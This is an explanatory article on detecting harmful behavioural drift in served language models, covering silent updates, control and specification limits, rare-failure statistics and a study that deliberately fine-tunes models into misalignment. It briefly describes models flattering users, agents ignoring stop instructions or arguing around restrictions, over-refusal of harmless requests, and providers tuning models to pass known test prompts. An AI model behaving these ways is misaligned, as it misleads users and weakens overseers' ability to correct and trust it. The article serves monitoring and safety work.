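# Telling harmless AI model updates from harmful behavioural drift

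## What changes when a model is updated, and what makes a change harmful

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment using probabilities it computes from the text so far. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run the largest models on their own machines. People reach them over the internet through a chat page or an API, which lets other software send requests and receive answers. A company that runs a model for others is its *provider*, and a business that builds a product on it is a *deployer*.

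Providers often change the AI systems they serve, and any such change is an *update*. Most updates fix faults, cut costs or add abilities, but a few make the model less honest, less safe or harder for people to control. People who monitor a model have to detect the harmful updates without flagging ordinary improvements, often using little more than the model's answers. Many of the methods for doing this come from manufacturing. In May 1924, Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories sketched the first modern chart for detecting unwanted change in a production process.

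### The parts of a served model

An AI model's answers can change when its provider changes the *weights*, the billions of numbers the model acquires in training, or any part of the software around them. That software usually handles a request in several steps. It puts a *system prompt*, a standing set of instructions, before the user's words, and it may also look up documents and add them, which engineers call retrieval. A classifier, often a smaller model, screens the request for forbidden topics, and a router selects which model or machine will answer. The chosen model computes probabilities, a sampling routine uses them to pick the words, and another filter may check the result before the user sees it.

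*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts model updates into three layers. The model layer contains the weights, which a provider can change by further training, by distillation (training one model to imitate another) or by quantization (storing the numbers at lower precision to save memory). The system layer contains the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, tools, routing, the computation allowed per answer and the tokenizer, which splits text into fragments. At the surface layer, the chat page and the API may behave differently under the same product name, or the provider may switch models mid-conversation.

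Several updates in 2026 changed how a model ran or behaved without changing its weights. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster on 3 February by reworking its serving software, without changing the weights. On 25 September it fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images. It kept the models' names the same and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. In April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, to make answers shorter. Together with other prompt changes, the instruction made the code worse, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later.

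Two products can differ only in their filters. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, but Fable's safeguards send queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's figures put this at fewer than 5% of sessions. A tester who sends Fable a set of dangerous requests may therefore be measuring Opus part of the time.

### What a model name fixes

A *snapshot* is one fixed version of a model. An *alias* is a name that the provider can point at newer versions. Google Cloud offers aliases that move to each new stable Gemini model automatically. OpenAI's alias chat-latest moved to a new snapshot four times between late May and early October 2026, and each time the company recommended other models for production use. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the name deepseek-chat stayed the same for nineteen months across ten documented releases of the model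 behind it.

Pinning a snapshot removes this source of change but not others. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises fixed weights for the life of a model ID, but the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can still change, occasionally with small effects on behaviour. Anthropic says such an infrastructure update is the most likely cause when a model with a stable ID starts to behave unexpectedly. Behaviour can also depend on the host. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not. Together AI states that it serves the open model gpt-oss-120b at low precision, while Groq serves the same weights without disclosing the precision.

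These changes need not be secret. A *silent update* changes behaviour without public notice tied to a named version and date, so OpenAI's image repair does not count as silent, even though the names did not change. Outsiders still cannot rely on notices, because Abraham and Bucknall surveyed nine providers and found none that lets an outsider confirm which version is running.

### Drift is a change in a distribution

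Because the sampling routine draws words at random, one prompt can produce many different answers. What a model has for each prompt is a distribution of answers, and a change of behaviour is a change in that distribution. In practice a watcher picks one behaviour, fixes a set of prompts $x_1, \dots, x_m$ (a *battery*), and estimates how often the behaviour appears at time $t$:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} P_t(\text{the answer shows the behaviour} \mid x_i)$$

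*Behavioural drift* is a change in $r_t$ over time, measured on comparable prompts. The prompts must be comparable because if more people start asking about explosives, the refusal rate in everyday traffic goes up even though the model hasn't changed.

A single odd answer is almost no evidence that a model has changed. If the old model refused a borderline request 20% of the time, one refusal from the updated model could easily be chance. Over 1,000 independent answers, a 20% refusal rate would produce about 200 refusals, give or take about 25, so 300 would be strong evidence of change.

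Random variation between runs can look like a model update. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave 25 programming prompts to several Claude models, with three to five runs each. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They interpreted this as a sign of a silent infrastructure change. They may be right, but in their repeated runs, identical prompts also produced a pass in one run and a fail in another. A model with a constant 20% failure rate on a test will produce a pass followed by a fail in 16% of pairs of runs.

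### Control limits and specification limits

Even a real change need not be bad, which is why factory engineers have long kept two sets of limits separate. SPC for Excel's *Control Limits and Specifications* (2022) gives an example with 25 measurements of a product, which average 50.01. *Control limits* are calculated entirely from the process's past data and are usually set three standard deviations either side of the average, here at 39.71 and 60.30. *Specification limits* come from what the customer needs, which here is for every item to measure between 35 and 65, so they can't be calculated from process data.

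A measurement of 62 would be outside the control limits but within the specification, which means that something has probably happened to the machine but the item is still good. If the customer had needed 55 or less, the same steady machine would have been producing rejects all along. *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, says that "in control" only means that the process is statistically predictable.

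The same two kinds of limit apply to a model. Suppose a provider collects 4,000 answers to dangerous requests every week and counts how many give real help. The share has averaged 1.0%, so the control limits, which allow for chance variation, are near 0.5% and 1.5%. The provider has also decided that the share must never exceed 2%, whatever the model did before. Four cases follow.

| | Within specification (2% or less) | Outside specification (above 2%) |
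|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | The share stays near 1.0%. No alarm, and nothing is wrong. | The share has been near 3.0% from the start. No alarm, though the model is unsafe. |
| **Changed** | The share goes from 1.0% to 1.7%. Alarm, though the model is still acceptable. | The share goes from 1.0% to 3.0%. Alarm, and the drift is harmful. |

A change detector compares answers from two periods and reports whether they differ. Its calculation does not include the 2% limit, so it raises the same alarm for both cases in the bottom row. Reporting the size of the change does not solve this, because a model that goes from 0.2% to 1.5% moves 1.3 points and remains acceptable, while one that goes from 1.8% to 2.4% moves only 0.6 points and exceeds the limit. The detector also raises no alarm for the model that has always been at 3.0%, which is over the limit but, strictly speaking, has not drifted.

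The factory analogy fails for changes that leave the product within specification. Donald Wheeler, the statistician who named the four states, called this one the "brink of chaos", and the standard advice is to find the cause and remove it if it hurts the process. But a model provider changes its product on purpose. If a declared update explains the shift, it is sensible to accept it and calculate new control limits, which NIST allows after a major change to the process. An unexplained shift is worth investigating even when the model is still within specification.

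Redrawing the control limits after each update can hide a gradual increase. Three updates that each add 0.4 percentage points would take the share from 1.0% to 2.2%, but if the provider redraws the limits around each new level, all three could pass without setting off an alarm. The third would still exceed the specification limit, provided that nobody has moved it.

### Which drift matters for alignment

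*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system does what people intend and stays honest, safe and open to their control. Harmful drift here means a change that pushes an alignment-related behaviour outside its specification limit. Many damaging changes don't meet this definition. For example, if a model starts wrapping its data in an extra layer of formatting, a deployer's software may crash. That is a serious fault, but it doesn't make the model less honest or safe.

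Stricter refusals are harder to classify as harmless or harmful. The provider usually wants the model to refuse more requests for help with weapons, but refusing more questions from nurses about drug doses makes the model less useful and can cause harm. A single refusal rate counts both kinds of refusal, so there have to be separate limits on how often the model helps with dangerous requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

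An update that makes a model more flattering makes it less honest. The model praises a poor plan or agrees with a false claim because the user would like it to, as happened with a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. This drift doesn't break any software, and some of the people it affects will enjoy it, so complaints are not a reliable way to detect it.

A model that becomes less willing to accept correction is harder to control. An agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) might continue after its operator has told it to stop, or argue its way around a new restriction. A crude measurement of this can mislead, because a model that abandons a correct answer whenever a user objects will look open to correction when it is actually flattering the user. The test battery therefore needs correct objections, mistaken objections and legitimate instructions to stop, each scored separately.

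Fine-tuning (further training) on one narrow task can worsen a model's behaviour in unrelated areas, so the stated purpose of an update is not enough to determine which of these behaviours to check.

### One change, several verdicts

Providers, deployers and safety teams also classify changes differently. OpenAI counts changes in model behaviour between snapshots as backwards-compatible, according to a copy of its API reference hosted by Apidog. This is reasonable for the provider, since requests still go through and outputs vary anyway, but a deployer may find that its product no longer works. The example contract that Chishti and colleagues propose for a programming assistant requires 100% valid formatting and no security violations, so a change that OpenAI would call compatible could breach it. In their trial, some newer Claude models returned an empty data file on security grounds, where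 the older Haiku 3.5 had filled it in. A safety team might consider that an improvement, while the deployer might treat it as an outage.

Users and developers can judge the same trade of quality for speed differently. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, the amount of work the model does before answering. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, the company did so because the lower setting was much faster in internal tests and only slightly worse on most tasks. Users found the tool less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

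European rules attach duties to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining either term, as Abraham and Bucknall point out. The European Commission offers an indicative threshold based on computing power, but it applies mainly to fine-tuning. Rewriting a system prompt requires no training, so it would fall below any such threshold however much it changed the model's answers. Abraham and Bucknall propose that measured behaviour trigger these duties instead, but they leave open which behaviours should count and how much drift is too much.

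### False alarms and misses

In quality control, a *false alarm* is a signal when nothing has changed, and a *miss* is a real change without a signal. According to NIST, a control chart with three-sigma limits gives a false alarm about once in 371 points if the data meet the chart's assumptions. A provider that checks one behaviour a day would therefore get one false alarm a year on average, and a provider that checks twenty behaviours a day on independent charts would get one about every nineteen days. Extra rules that look for runs and trends catch smaller shifts, but they raise the false alarm rate to about one in 92 points.

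When the goal is to detect harm, an alarm over an acceptable update counts as false, even if the update did change the model's behaviour. Suppose a provider ships fifty updates a year, each of which measurably alters behaviour, and one does harm. A perfect change detector will raise fifty alarms, and forty-nine of them will be false. Misses also include a harmful change that the watcher detected, examined and wrongly passed.

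A false alarm in a factory stops the line while someone looks for a cause that does not exist, and Maghsoodloo, in notes on quality control, calls this very expensive. A false alarm about a model takes up engineers' time and delays an update that may itself fix a safety fault. An unnecessary rollback brings back the faults the update had fixed. After forty-nine false alarms, people may also give the fiftieth alarm less attention than it needs.

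A missed harmful change does more damage the longer it lasts and the more people use the model. Anthropic's tests before the April prompt change were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality (InfoQ, 2026), and the model wrote worse code for several days. Misses are more serious when they involve dangerous requests. If people send a model a million of these, the rise from 1.0% to 3.0% in the example above means 20,000 more answers that give real help. With wider limits, the provider would get fewer false alarms but miss more such rises. If the limits stay fixed in percentage points, collecting more answers per check reduces both false alarms and the chance of missing a rise that exceeds the limits.

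## Setting limits on a model's behaviour

People have to decide which behaviours get a specification limit, and set a number for each, before they can call a drift harmful. They can use statistics to help check that number, but not to choose it.

### Which behaviours get a limit

Published behaviour specifications are a convenient starting list. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, contains hundreds of rules. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), these rules differ in who can override them. The hard rules are mostly prohibitions, such as the one against contributing to catastrophic risks, and no user or developer can override them. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can change. Tone and style are weaker defaults, which the model may adapt without being asked.

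In rough order of priority, breaches of hard rules need strict limits, and declines in honesty need a limit too, measured in conversations where nobody has asked for a one-sided answer. Changes in tone usually need no limit unless the model has started to flatter people.

A written list will still have gaps, because people who write prompts leave many requirements unstated. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how changing a model affects whether its answers meet unstated requirements. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. Each prompt stated only ten of its task's twenty requirements. Scripts and an AI judge then checked the answers, and the judge agreed with people 95.6% of the time on a sample.

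They compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. From one version to the next, the models met most requirements at least as often as before, but in 22.9% of cases they met them less often. Compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the requirements that the prompt left unstated, almost twice the share for stated ones. The update from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to the August version made answers 48% less likely to be easy to skim.

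The 22.9% figure probably includes some noise. Each task had about 100 test examples, so one changed answer could move a score by a point. Chance is a much less likely explanation for falls of more than 20%. The requirements were mostly about content and format, and the models date from 2024, so the percentages may not apply to honesty or safety in current models. But the finding suggests that anyone monitoring a model should test behaviours that nobody specified because the old model always got them right.

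Yang and colleagues found that models followed each requirement less reliably when a prompt contained more of them, with drops of up to 19%. Writing every requirement into the prompt therefore does not solve the problem, but developers can leave a requirement out of the prompt and still test it and set a limit for it. This matters most when a model rarely breaks a requirement but the consequences are serious when it does. Yang and colleagues give the example of a travel adviser that must not suggest dangerous activities.

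### Ceilings, floors and bands

Many harmful behaviours, such as *harmful compliance* (the share of dangerous requests on which the model gives real help), need only an upper limit. Good behaviours need a lower limit, such as the minimum share of "stop" instructions that an agent must obey.

A model can fail by complying with harmful requests or by refusing harmless ones. Under the October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025), the model should follow users' and developers' instructions except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a limited, safe answer, so refusing outside those categories is also a fault. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should provide the plan, and it breaks the Spec if it first raises the ethics of selling tobacco. The limits on harmful compliance and on refusing harmless requests are therefore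 both maximums, each with its own set of tests.

A *band*, with an upper and a lower limit, suits a behaviour that can be too frequent or too rare on the same prompts. For example, an agent that rarely asks permission before deleting files may delete some that its user wanted. One that asks before every step is slow, and its users may start approving requests without reading them.

A limit can also be absolute, meaning a fixed number such as 4%, or relative, meaning a distance from a reference version, such as one percentage point above the rate of the version accepted in June. A relative limit can show that a model is getting worse while it is still far below the absolute limit, but it can be too loose for rare behaviours. If a failure happens 0.1% of the time, an allowance of one percentage point would let it rise to 1.1%, eleven times the original rate.

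### Where the number comes from

**A published specification or a contract** is the most legitimate source of limits, because people can read and debate it before a test gives an awkward result, and because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. But it usually states its rules in words, without numbers. "Do not lie" doesn't specify an acceptable rate of lying, and if it means that the model must never lie, every current model fails.

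Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, show that models do not always follow such rules. They and their colleagues at OpenAI divided the Model Spec into 225 clauses and used 596 prompts to test whether models complied with them. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and only a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking.

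Turning these results into a limit of, say, 85% compliance would be a mistake. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores do not reflect how important each clause is or how often it matters in real use. A model could gain points on formatting and lose them on dangerous requests. The Spec also describes only the model, not the filters and monitoring around it. Someone still has to set a numerical limit for each important behaviour in the system people actually use.

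**Expected harm** gives a way to calculate that number. If a model fails on a share $r$ of relevant requests, receives $N$ of them in a month, and does harm $s$ with each failure, the expected harm is

$$H = r \times N \times s$$

Anyone who can state the most harm they will accept, $H_{\max}$, can turn the formula round to get the limit:

$$r_{\max} = \frac{H_{\max}}{N \times s}$$

Suppose a deployer's assistant receives 500 requests a month for help with petty fraud. The deployer decides that its staff can deal with the consequences of at most 20 harmful answers a month. If each harmful answer counts as one unit of harm, the specification limit is 20/500, or 4%. The deployer tests the assistant with 200 prompts a day. The version it has accepted gives harmful help on 2% of them in the long run, which is the baseline rate.

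This method has the advantage of tying the limit to consequences. It allows a higher failure rate for a minor harm than for a grave one, and it shows when a limit is out of date. If the deployer's traffic doubled to 1,000 such requests a month, keeping harmful answers to the same 20 would require halving the limit to 2%, even if the model had not changed.

The inputs are hard to know, though, because severity is often a guess and people who want to misuse a model may write requests very different from those in the test battery. Multiplying also treats a thousand small harms as equal to one harm a thousand times as large, which many people would reject when the large harm is a death. A separate hard limit is safer than an average for the most serious harms.

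**The variation that harmless changes produce** is a third source of limits. A provider can make several changes it believes are harmless, such as moving the model to faster machines or rewording a system prompt, and record how much each behaviour shifts. A limit set outside that range will produce few false alarms. Some tests base their tolerance on the model's sampling settings for a similar reason.

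Harmless variation can be large. Yang and colleagues found that the rate at which a model met an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9% across different prompts, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. A much tighter limit would flag harmless rewordings. But a limit set from harmless variation is a control limit, even if somebody labels it a specification limit. A model whose harmful compliance varies between 1% and 6% after trivial changes would be given a looser limit because it is erratic. The range of harmless variation can instead show whether a limit is practical. If that range is wider than the harm limit allows, the provider should make the model steadier and keep the limit.

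**An accepted older version** is often the easiest standard to apply. The watcher runs the same battery of tests on both versions and checks whether the new one is worse by more than a set amount, which statisticians call a non-inferiority margin. Faults in the tests matter less because they affect both versions. Guo and Wolfe also recommend comparing models with one another over relying on absolute scores. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers they surveyed publish safety comparisons between versions, which gives outsiders some data to use.

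However, the old version may have been bad, and people may have accepted it only because they had nothing better. It may also become unavailable. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, so anyone who wanted to rerun it after that had to use another host. People monitoring a model should therefore save the old version's answers, along with the prompts and settings that produced them. They should also compare every new version with the same old one, because otherwise a series of small declines can add up to a large one without being noticed.

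The absolute limit is better based on expected harm or a published rule, because neither changes when the model does. A comparison with an older version works well as a second, tighter limit. The deployer in the example could refuse any version above 4% and also investigate any version more than one percentage point worse than the current 2%. Laws may add other thresholds.

A provider that knows the test prompts and the limit can tune its model to meet that limit. Abraham and Bucknall warn that a provider may optimise for the reference prompts while behaviour drifts elsewhere. They suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders keep some private, though they expect this only to reduce the problem.

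### A limit on the rate is not a limit on one day's count

The deployer's 4% limit applies to the *underlying rate*, the share of harmful answers the model would give over a very long run of comparable requests. One day's test of 200 answers gives only an estimate of that rate, so a day with more than 8 harmful answers (4% of 200) does not necessarily mean the model has breached the limit. The table shows what would happen if every answer had the same chance of being harmful and the answers were independent.

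| Underlying rate | Within the 4% limit? | Chance of more than 8 harmful answers in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Yes | 2% |
| 4% | Yes, just | 41% |
| 5% | No | 67% |
| 6% | No | 85% |

An unchanged model at 2% would break this rule on about seven days a year. A model at 5%, which is over the limit, would pass on one day in three.

It is better to estimate the range of underlying rates consistent with the data. If 8 of a day's 200 answers are harmful, a 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1.7% to 7.7%, so one day's results aren't enough to tell whether the model is within its limit. A week of testing gives 1,400 answers. If 28 of those are harmful, the interval runs from about 1.3% to 2.9%, entirely below 4%. However, waiting a week for the narrower interval would leave a bad update in use during that time.

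The deployer also needs to decide in advance what to do when the interval includes the limit. For a minor harm, it might keep serving the model while it collects more answers. For a serious one, it might hold the update back until the whole interval is below the limit.

### Why factory measures of capability fit badly

Factories have a standard way to compare a stable process with its specification limits. NIST's *What is Process Capability?* defines the index $C_{pk}$ for a process with average $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$, and upper and lower specification limits USL and LSL:

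$$C_{pk} = \min\left[\frac{\text{USL}-\mu}{3\sigma},\ \frac{\mu-\text{LSL}}{3\sigma}\right]$$

The index, $C_{pk}$, is the distance from the average to the nearer limit, divided by three standard deviations. In NIST's example, the limits are 8 and 20, the average is 16 and the standard deviation is 2, so $C_{pk}$ is 4/6, or 0.67. NIST wants at least 1.0, so it calls this a poor process. The usual reading of the index assumes that measurements follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

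A single answer from a model is either harmful or not, so the deployer can't measure how far it is from a 4% limit. The deployer could instead measure the percentage of harmful answers each day. Because there is only an upper limit, the calculation uses only the first of the two fractions. The average is 2% and the standard deviation from chance alone is about 0.99 percentage points, so the index is (4 − 2)/(3 × 0.99), or 0.67. The model fails NIST's standard, although its average rate is half the limit.

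If the deployer sent 800 prompts a day, the standard deviation would halve and the index would rise to about 1.35, so the same model would pass comfortably. In manufacturing, $\sigma$ measures how much the parts differ, but here it depends mostly on how many prompts the deployer sent.

Rare failures make this worse. A model that fails once in 10,000 requests has a 55% chance of producing no failures in thirty days of testing, or 6,000 answers. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so calculating the index would mean dividing by zero. NIST suggests transforming the data or using percentiles when measurements aren't normal, but neither helps when every measurement is zero.

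*Tolerance intervals* have a similar problem. *Normal Tolerance Interval Procedures in the tolerance Package* (Young, 2017) defines them as bounds that contain at least a given proportion of a population, with a given confidence. For example, an engineer might use one to claim with 95% confidence that at least 99% of bolts are between 9.9 and 10.1 millimetres wide. (In drift tests, "tolerance" instead means the amount of change the test accepts.) The nonparametric version does not assume a bell curve, but it still assumes a continuous distribution, according to Minitab's *Methods and formulas for the tolerance intervals in Tolerance Intervals (Nonnormal Distribution)*.

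Yes-or-no answers take only two values, such as 0 for harmless and 1 for harmful. Whether the underlying failure rate is 2% or 4%, a range that covers 95% of the deployer's answers needs to contain only 0, and a range that covers 99% has to include both values. Neither range helps the deployer judge whether the model is within its limit. The deployer can judge that directly from a confidence interval for the failure rate.

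### Rare and severe failures

A battery with no failures still leaves room for a sizeable failure rate. If a model fails with probability $p$, its chance of giving $n$ clean answers in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the *rule of three*. The statistician Hanley set it out in 1983 in "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?", according to *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, which recommends the rule to surgeons. Drug researchers use it to plan safety studies. For *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a painkiller study, researchers planned to include 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver trouble, the true rate would probably be below 2.4 per 1,000.

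If the deployer finds no failures in a day's 200 answers, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.5%. That is low enough for a 4% limit but far too high for a severe behaviour, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. If the limit were one failure in 100,000 requests, the deployer would need 300,000 answers without a failure. At 200 a day, that would take more than four years, and the model would probably have changed many times by then.

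Small batteries are just as weak at detecting a rise. If a severe failure became ten times as common, from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, about 98% of daily batteries would still find no failures. Broad test suites spread their prompts even more thinly. The OpenAI suite averages fewer than three prompts per clause, and three clean answers on a clause leave an upper bound of 63% on the failure rate. Guo and Wolfe accept that the suite offers only a low-resolution view, and they use other tests for specific dangers.

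The rule also assumes that the test prompts are a fair sample of the requests that matter. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the search for harm was, as well as how many patients it covered. A model may refuse a million polite requests for a weapon recipe and still answer a disguised one. Guarding against severe behaviours therefore requires people who try to trigger them, monitoring of real use, and safeguards outside the model. The limit can also apply to something easier to measure, such as how often expert attackers get past the safeguards in a fixed number of hours.

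Putting the rule-of-three bound into the expected-harm formula can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a deployer has 200 clean answers on one behaviour and 20,000 on another. Over a million uses of each, the bounds are 15,000 failures for the first and 150 for the second. If the deployer spends its money accordingly, most will go to the behaviour it has tested less, even if it has good reasons to think that failure is very unlikely there.

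Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that being conservative in this way can backfire. They recommend Bayesian estimates, which start with a *prior*, meaning how likely each failure rate seemed before the test, and adjust it to the results. The prior should include everything known about the behaviour. Supposedly neutral priors can give different estimates. After 200 answers with no failures, for example, two common ones give average failure rates of 0.5% and 0.25%.

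The natural prior for an updated model is the record of earlier versions. That record is less informative after an update, since the update may have changed the behaviour being judged. A cautious observer can give the old record less weight and check whether the decision would be different without it.

### When the specification itself changes

A limit taken from a published document can change when the document is revised. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, reorganising it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

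OpenAI dropped most of the detailed style guidance from its Model Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), so a battery that tests the dropped rules no longer measures anything OpenAI asks for. The revised spec keeps objectivity as a strong default. A user can ask for a particular point of view, but the model should not adopt one because it guesses that the user would like it, so a limit on flattery still has a clear basis in the spec.

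Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the most important prohibitions, the "red line principles", unchanged. But the rule about controlling the side effects of an agent's actions moved from the highest level of authority to one that users can explicitly override. An agent that causes a side effect with its user's express permission might therefore break the old rule but comply with the new one. The practical difference may be small. Mowshowitz reports that Claude Opus thought the change made no difference, given what users could already do.

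Broad values are also harder to score than detailed rules. Two people can easily agree on whether an answer includes a summary but may disagree on whether it shows care. OpenAI wants it to be clear to readers whether an answer is within the limits. Scorers are most likely to disagree on difficult cases, and Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new version is that many of its added examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on those cases.

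A change in the rules can be mistaken for a change in the model. Suppose an old model breaks the 2025 Spec in 10% of its test answers, and its replacement breaks the 2026 Spec in 9%. If the watcher regrades the old model's saved answers by the 2026 Spec and finds violations in 7%, the new model is two points worse on the same rules, even though the reported rate fell by one point. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge a similar problem in their own results, where part of the newer models' advantage comes from judging older models by rules written after those models were trained.

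OpenAI gives each version of the Spec a date, so someone monitoring a model can record which version a limit came from. But Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine providers ties its content policy to a particular model version. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) say in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that there is little independent advice on writing such documents.

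Even a current specification doesn't describe what current models do. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to be up to three months ahead of its models, so a new model can break a new rule without having become worse. When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec is reasonable if the rule was a mistake, but it also lets a provider make a violation compliant by editing a document. OpenAI itself warns of an "unstable moving target".

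Deployers and safety teams can protect themselves by keeping their own dated limits. When the source document changes, they can decide whether to adopt the change and record their reason before they see the next model's scores. For example, a deployer whose agents move money could keep its old limit on side effects even though OpenAI now lets users override that rule.

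## Building a measurement that separates change from noise

A specification limit is useful only if someone can measure the behaviour precisely enough to tell whether the model has crossed it. Suppose a provider reports that misaligned answers went from 0.4% to 0.9% after an update. Two runs of an unchanged model also give different rates, so a reader can't tell whether the update caused the increase without knowing how much the rate varies between runs.

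Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, treats the measurement of drift as a laboratory would treat a new scale. A technician weighs the same object twice, weighs objects of known mass, and then states the smallest difference the scale can detect. Kaplan did the equivalent for language models, deliberately causing drift to know what the test should detect.

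### Causing drift on purpose

Kaplan used two models whose weights anyone can download. Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it answers, and its operator can switch this off. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has no reasoning phase. Kaplan fine-tuned both on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share that came with subtly harmful instead of correct advice. Kaplan made eleven fine-tuned versions of Qwen, with from 0% to 100% harmful advice, and four of Llama. All versions had the same questions and the same amount of training.

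The main batteries test behaviour unrelated to medicine. The *self-interest* battery tests whether the model turns down resources, access or autonomy that its task doesn't need. The *oversight* battery tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these two has 30 questions, each phrased six ways, for 180 prompts per battery. The third battery has 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and the model should refuse them all.

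A separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored the answers. The *aligned rate* is the share of answers it labelled aligned, and Kaplan reports drift as the percentage-point change in this rate. Hedged answers count as not aligned.

### Questions that leave room for change

If a model already gives the good answer 99% of the time, a large change in its tendencies may barely affect that rate. Suppose an update cuts the odds of a good answer to a third. A model that started at 50% falls to 25%, and about 55 independent answers from each version would usually be enough to detect the fall. A model that started at 99% falls only to 97%, and detecting that would take about 800 answers from each version. By Kaplan's calculation, detecting the rise from 0.4% to 0.9% would take about 4,000 from each.

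Kaplan therefore recommends writing questions on which the model's initial score is away from both ends of the scale. The study's own batteries only partly achieved this. With reasoning on, the unmodified Qwen gave the aligned answer to 96% of the self-interest prompts, which left almost no room to detect an improvement.

A model's failure rate on harder questions is not its failure rate in ordinary use. The deployer with a 4% limit on harmful help could write borderline requests that its assistant fails 30% of the time. These would reveal a shift sooner, but the deployer would still need ordinary requests to check whether the assistant stays within the limit.

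Each behaviour also needs its own score. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven dimensions of alignment with 47 questions. The overall aligned rate of the 100% harmful version was 2.6 points lower than before, well within the noise. But the rate fell by about 18 points on self-interest and about 16 on oversight, though the oversight result was borderline. Averaging across all seven dimensions diluted both drops. Kaplan then wrote new questions for these two behaviours, because picking the dimensions with the biggest drops tends to overstate their size. On the new questions, the aligned rate for self-interest fell by 12 points.

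### Paraphrases and pairs

Six paraphrases of one question provide less evidence than six independent questions. If a model always gave the same answer to all six paraphrases, 180 prompts would provide no more information than 30. Kaplan found that correlation between paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a similar problem in a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, where the correct margin of error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

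The remedy is to treat each question and its paraphrases as one unit. To get a confidence interval, Kaplan drew 30 questions at random from the set of 30, allowing repeats, and recalculated the drift using all the paraphrases of each question drawn. Kaplan repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Both versions should also answer the same questions. If $A$ and $B$ are the two versions' scores on a question, the variance of their difference is

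$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

Two versions of a model usually do badly on the same questions, so the covariance is positive and the paired comparison is less noisy. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measures this effect on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. When each model solves about half the problems, the difference between their scores must reach 11 points to be statistically significant if they answer different problems, but only 8 if they answer the same ones. Running each model many times on the same problems and averaging its scores lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

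Averaging removes only the noise from the model's random choice of words. Noise from the choice of questions remains, which matters to anyone who wants to measure self-interest in general and not just on these 30 prompts. Miller advises against lowering the temperature (the setting for how randomly the model picks words) to avoid the need for repeated answers, because this changes the behaviour under test. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, does these paired and clustered calculations.

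### Checking the scorer

A scorer makes two kinds of error: it misses some harmful answers and flags some harmless ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how these errors bias a reported rate. If the true share of harmful answers is $r$, the scorer catches a share $q_1$ of them, and it correctly passes a share $q_0$ of the harmless ones, the measured share will average

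$$\hat{p} = q_1 r + (1-q_0)(1-r)$$

Suppose a scorer correctly flags a fraction $q_1$ of harmful answers and correctly passes a fraction $q_0$ of harmless ones. If these rates stay steady, a change of $\Delta$ in the true share of harmful answers changes the measured share by $(q_1 + q_0 - 1)\Delta$. An imperfect scorer therefore understates drift, but it gets the direction right if it does better than chance. Kaplan's scorer for medical advice caught 77% of known harmful answers and passed every correct one, so a 10-point rise in harmful answers would appear as 7.7 points.

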